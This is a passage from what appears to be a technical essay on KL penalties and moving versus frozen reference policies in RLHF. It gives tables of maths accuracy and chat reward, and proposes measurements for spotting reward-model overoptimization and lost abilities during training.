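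The first part penalizes any change in how often the model is right, including an improvement. The last part preserves the reference's mix of mistakes. CoKL keeps only the comparison between correct answers, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi^+)$. If the reference solves a problem with one method 15% of the time and another 5% of the time, the policy can become right every time without a penalty, as long as it uses the two methods in a three-to-one ratio.

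The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics tests and the chat reward after the second stage.

| Penalty on mathematics prompts | Maths, 0.6B | Chat, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Chat, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Chat, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9% | −12.9 | 58.6% | −8.9 | 69.8% | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1% | 74.0 | 35.0% | 37.5 | 56.0% | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, all answers | 34.4% | 61.1 | 41.2% | 38.3 | 23.6% | 37.3 |
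| Forward KL, all answers | 35.8% | 67.6 | 52.1% | 36.6 | 62.3% | 50.0 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 36.8% | 69.3 | 52.2% | 36.7 | 62.2% | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4% | 74.4 | 52.5% | 38.1 | 62.2% | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost almost all of its mathematical ability. A frozen reference preserved much of it, but not with every kind of penalty. For the largest model, the usual reverse KL penalty left mathematical ability far worse than no penalty did. The researchers had tuned that penalty's strength only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so a poor setting may explain this result.

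The experiment has no moving reference, but its results suggest how one would affect mathematical ability. If the code copied the policy into the reference partway through chat training, the penalty would preserve the ability that remained but no longer pull the policy back toward what it had lost. With frequent copies, mathematics scores should approach those in the row without a penalty.

Solving the optimization problem exactly after each reset would preserve the mix of correct methods, because an exponential tilt never changes the relative odds of equally rewarded answers. In real training, sampling noise and incomplete optimization narrow the mix.

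The results also suggest a way to combine the two kinds of reference. On mathematics, CoKL scored within half a point of the forward KL restricted to correct answers, which amounts to supervised training on correct answers saved from the old model. When the researchers removed this training from CoKL, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept almost none of the benefit for mathematics. Developers could therefore let the KL reference move on the new task and use a fixed store of old answers to retain other skills. They would need to know in advance which skills to save answers for, which is unnecessary with a KL penalty toward $\pi_0$ on the new task.

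### The case for leaving a weak starting point

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who favour moving references, reply that "moving away from the SFT policy is not inherently bad" if it improves the results. Their best evidence is the plot of quality against KL on Anthropic-HH, where moving-reference models reached a higher peak quality at a greater distance from the SFT model.

A strong penalty for moving away from a weak initial policy also limits accuracy. The CoKL paper calculates this effect for a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. If the reference is right 10% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the best policy is right only 23% of the time under the usual reverse KL and 32% under the forward KL. Two exactly solved rounds of resets would raise the reverse KL figure to 45%, but halving $\beta$ would do the same without moving the reference.

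The pattern in Ackermann and colleagues' results is better support. On TL;DR, resets gained about 16 points for the two models with the lowest win rates before RL, about 8 for the next and nothing for the strongest. The AlpacaFarm results fall in the same order, though most of those differences are small enough to be noise. Model size and family also varied, so seven results can't establish that the starting policy's quality was the cause. A direct test would compare resets with a retuned fixed penalty on each of several SFT checkpoints of one model, from weak to strong.

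Wolf and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their SFT model was small, yet returning to it in each cycle worked better than continuing from a more heavily trained policy. Although this starting point was weak, the policy could move far from it because the penalty was so small, allowing a drift of more than 200 nats in every cycle. They acknowledge that restarting gives up some of the progress further optimization could make.

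If the initial policy is poor, the preference data usually consist of poor responses, so the reward model has been trained on few examples of what a much better policy would write. The developers with the most reason to move the reference away from the initial policy therefore also have the most reason to collect new comparisons during training.

### Measurements that separate the cases

Drift from the initial policy is the easiest quantity to track. Developers can keep the frozen copy of $\pi_0$ on disk and load it every few hundred steps to score a batch of responses, so it needn't take up memory throughout training.

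Measuring the reward model's error takes new labels. At each checkpoint, developers can sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have people or a trusted judge choose between them, and count how often the reward model agrees. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. A policy that has become less varied produces pairs that are harder to tell apart, so agreement can fall without any new flaw in the reward model. A second set of labels on the same pairs helps detect this by showing how often the judges agree with each other.

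The independent quality score should come from a judge that wasn't used to train the reward model or measure its error. It should also cover abilities the reward doesn't measure, such as refusing plainly harmful requests, and the initial policy should be scored as a baseline. The tests must not be so easy or so hard that every model gets nearly the same score, as happened with the jailbreak attacks.

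The combination of error and quality shows what rising drift means:

| Reward-model error | Independent quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rises | The policy is leaving a weak start and the reward is still valid |
| Rises | Rises | Real gains still outweigh the reward model's mistakes |
| Rises | Falls | Overoptimization |
| Steady | Falls | The policy is losing abilities that the reward doesn't test |

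If the reward model's error rises, developers need to either collect new comparisons and retrain it or stop training the policy. To address lost abilities, they need a penalty on the old tasks or training on saved answers, because new comparisons on the same task would do little to help.
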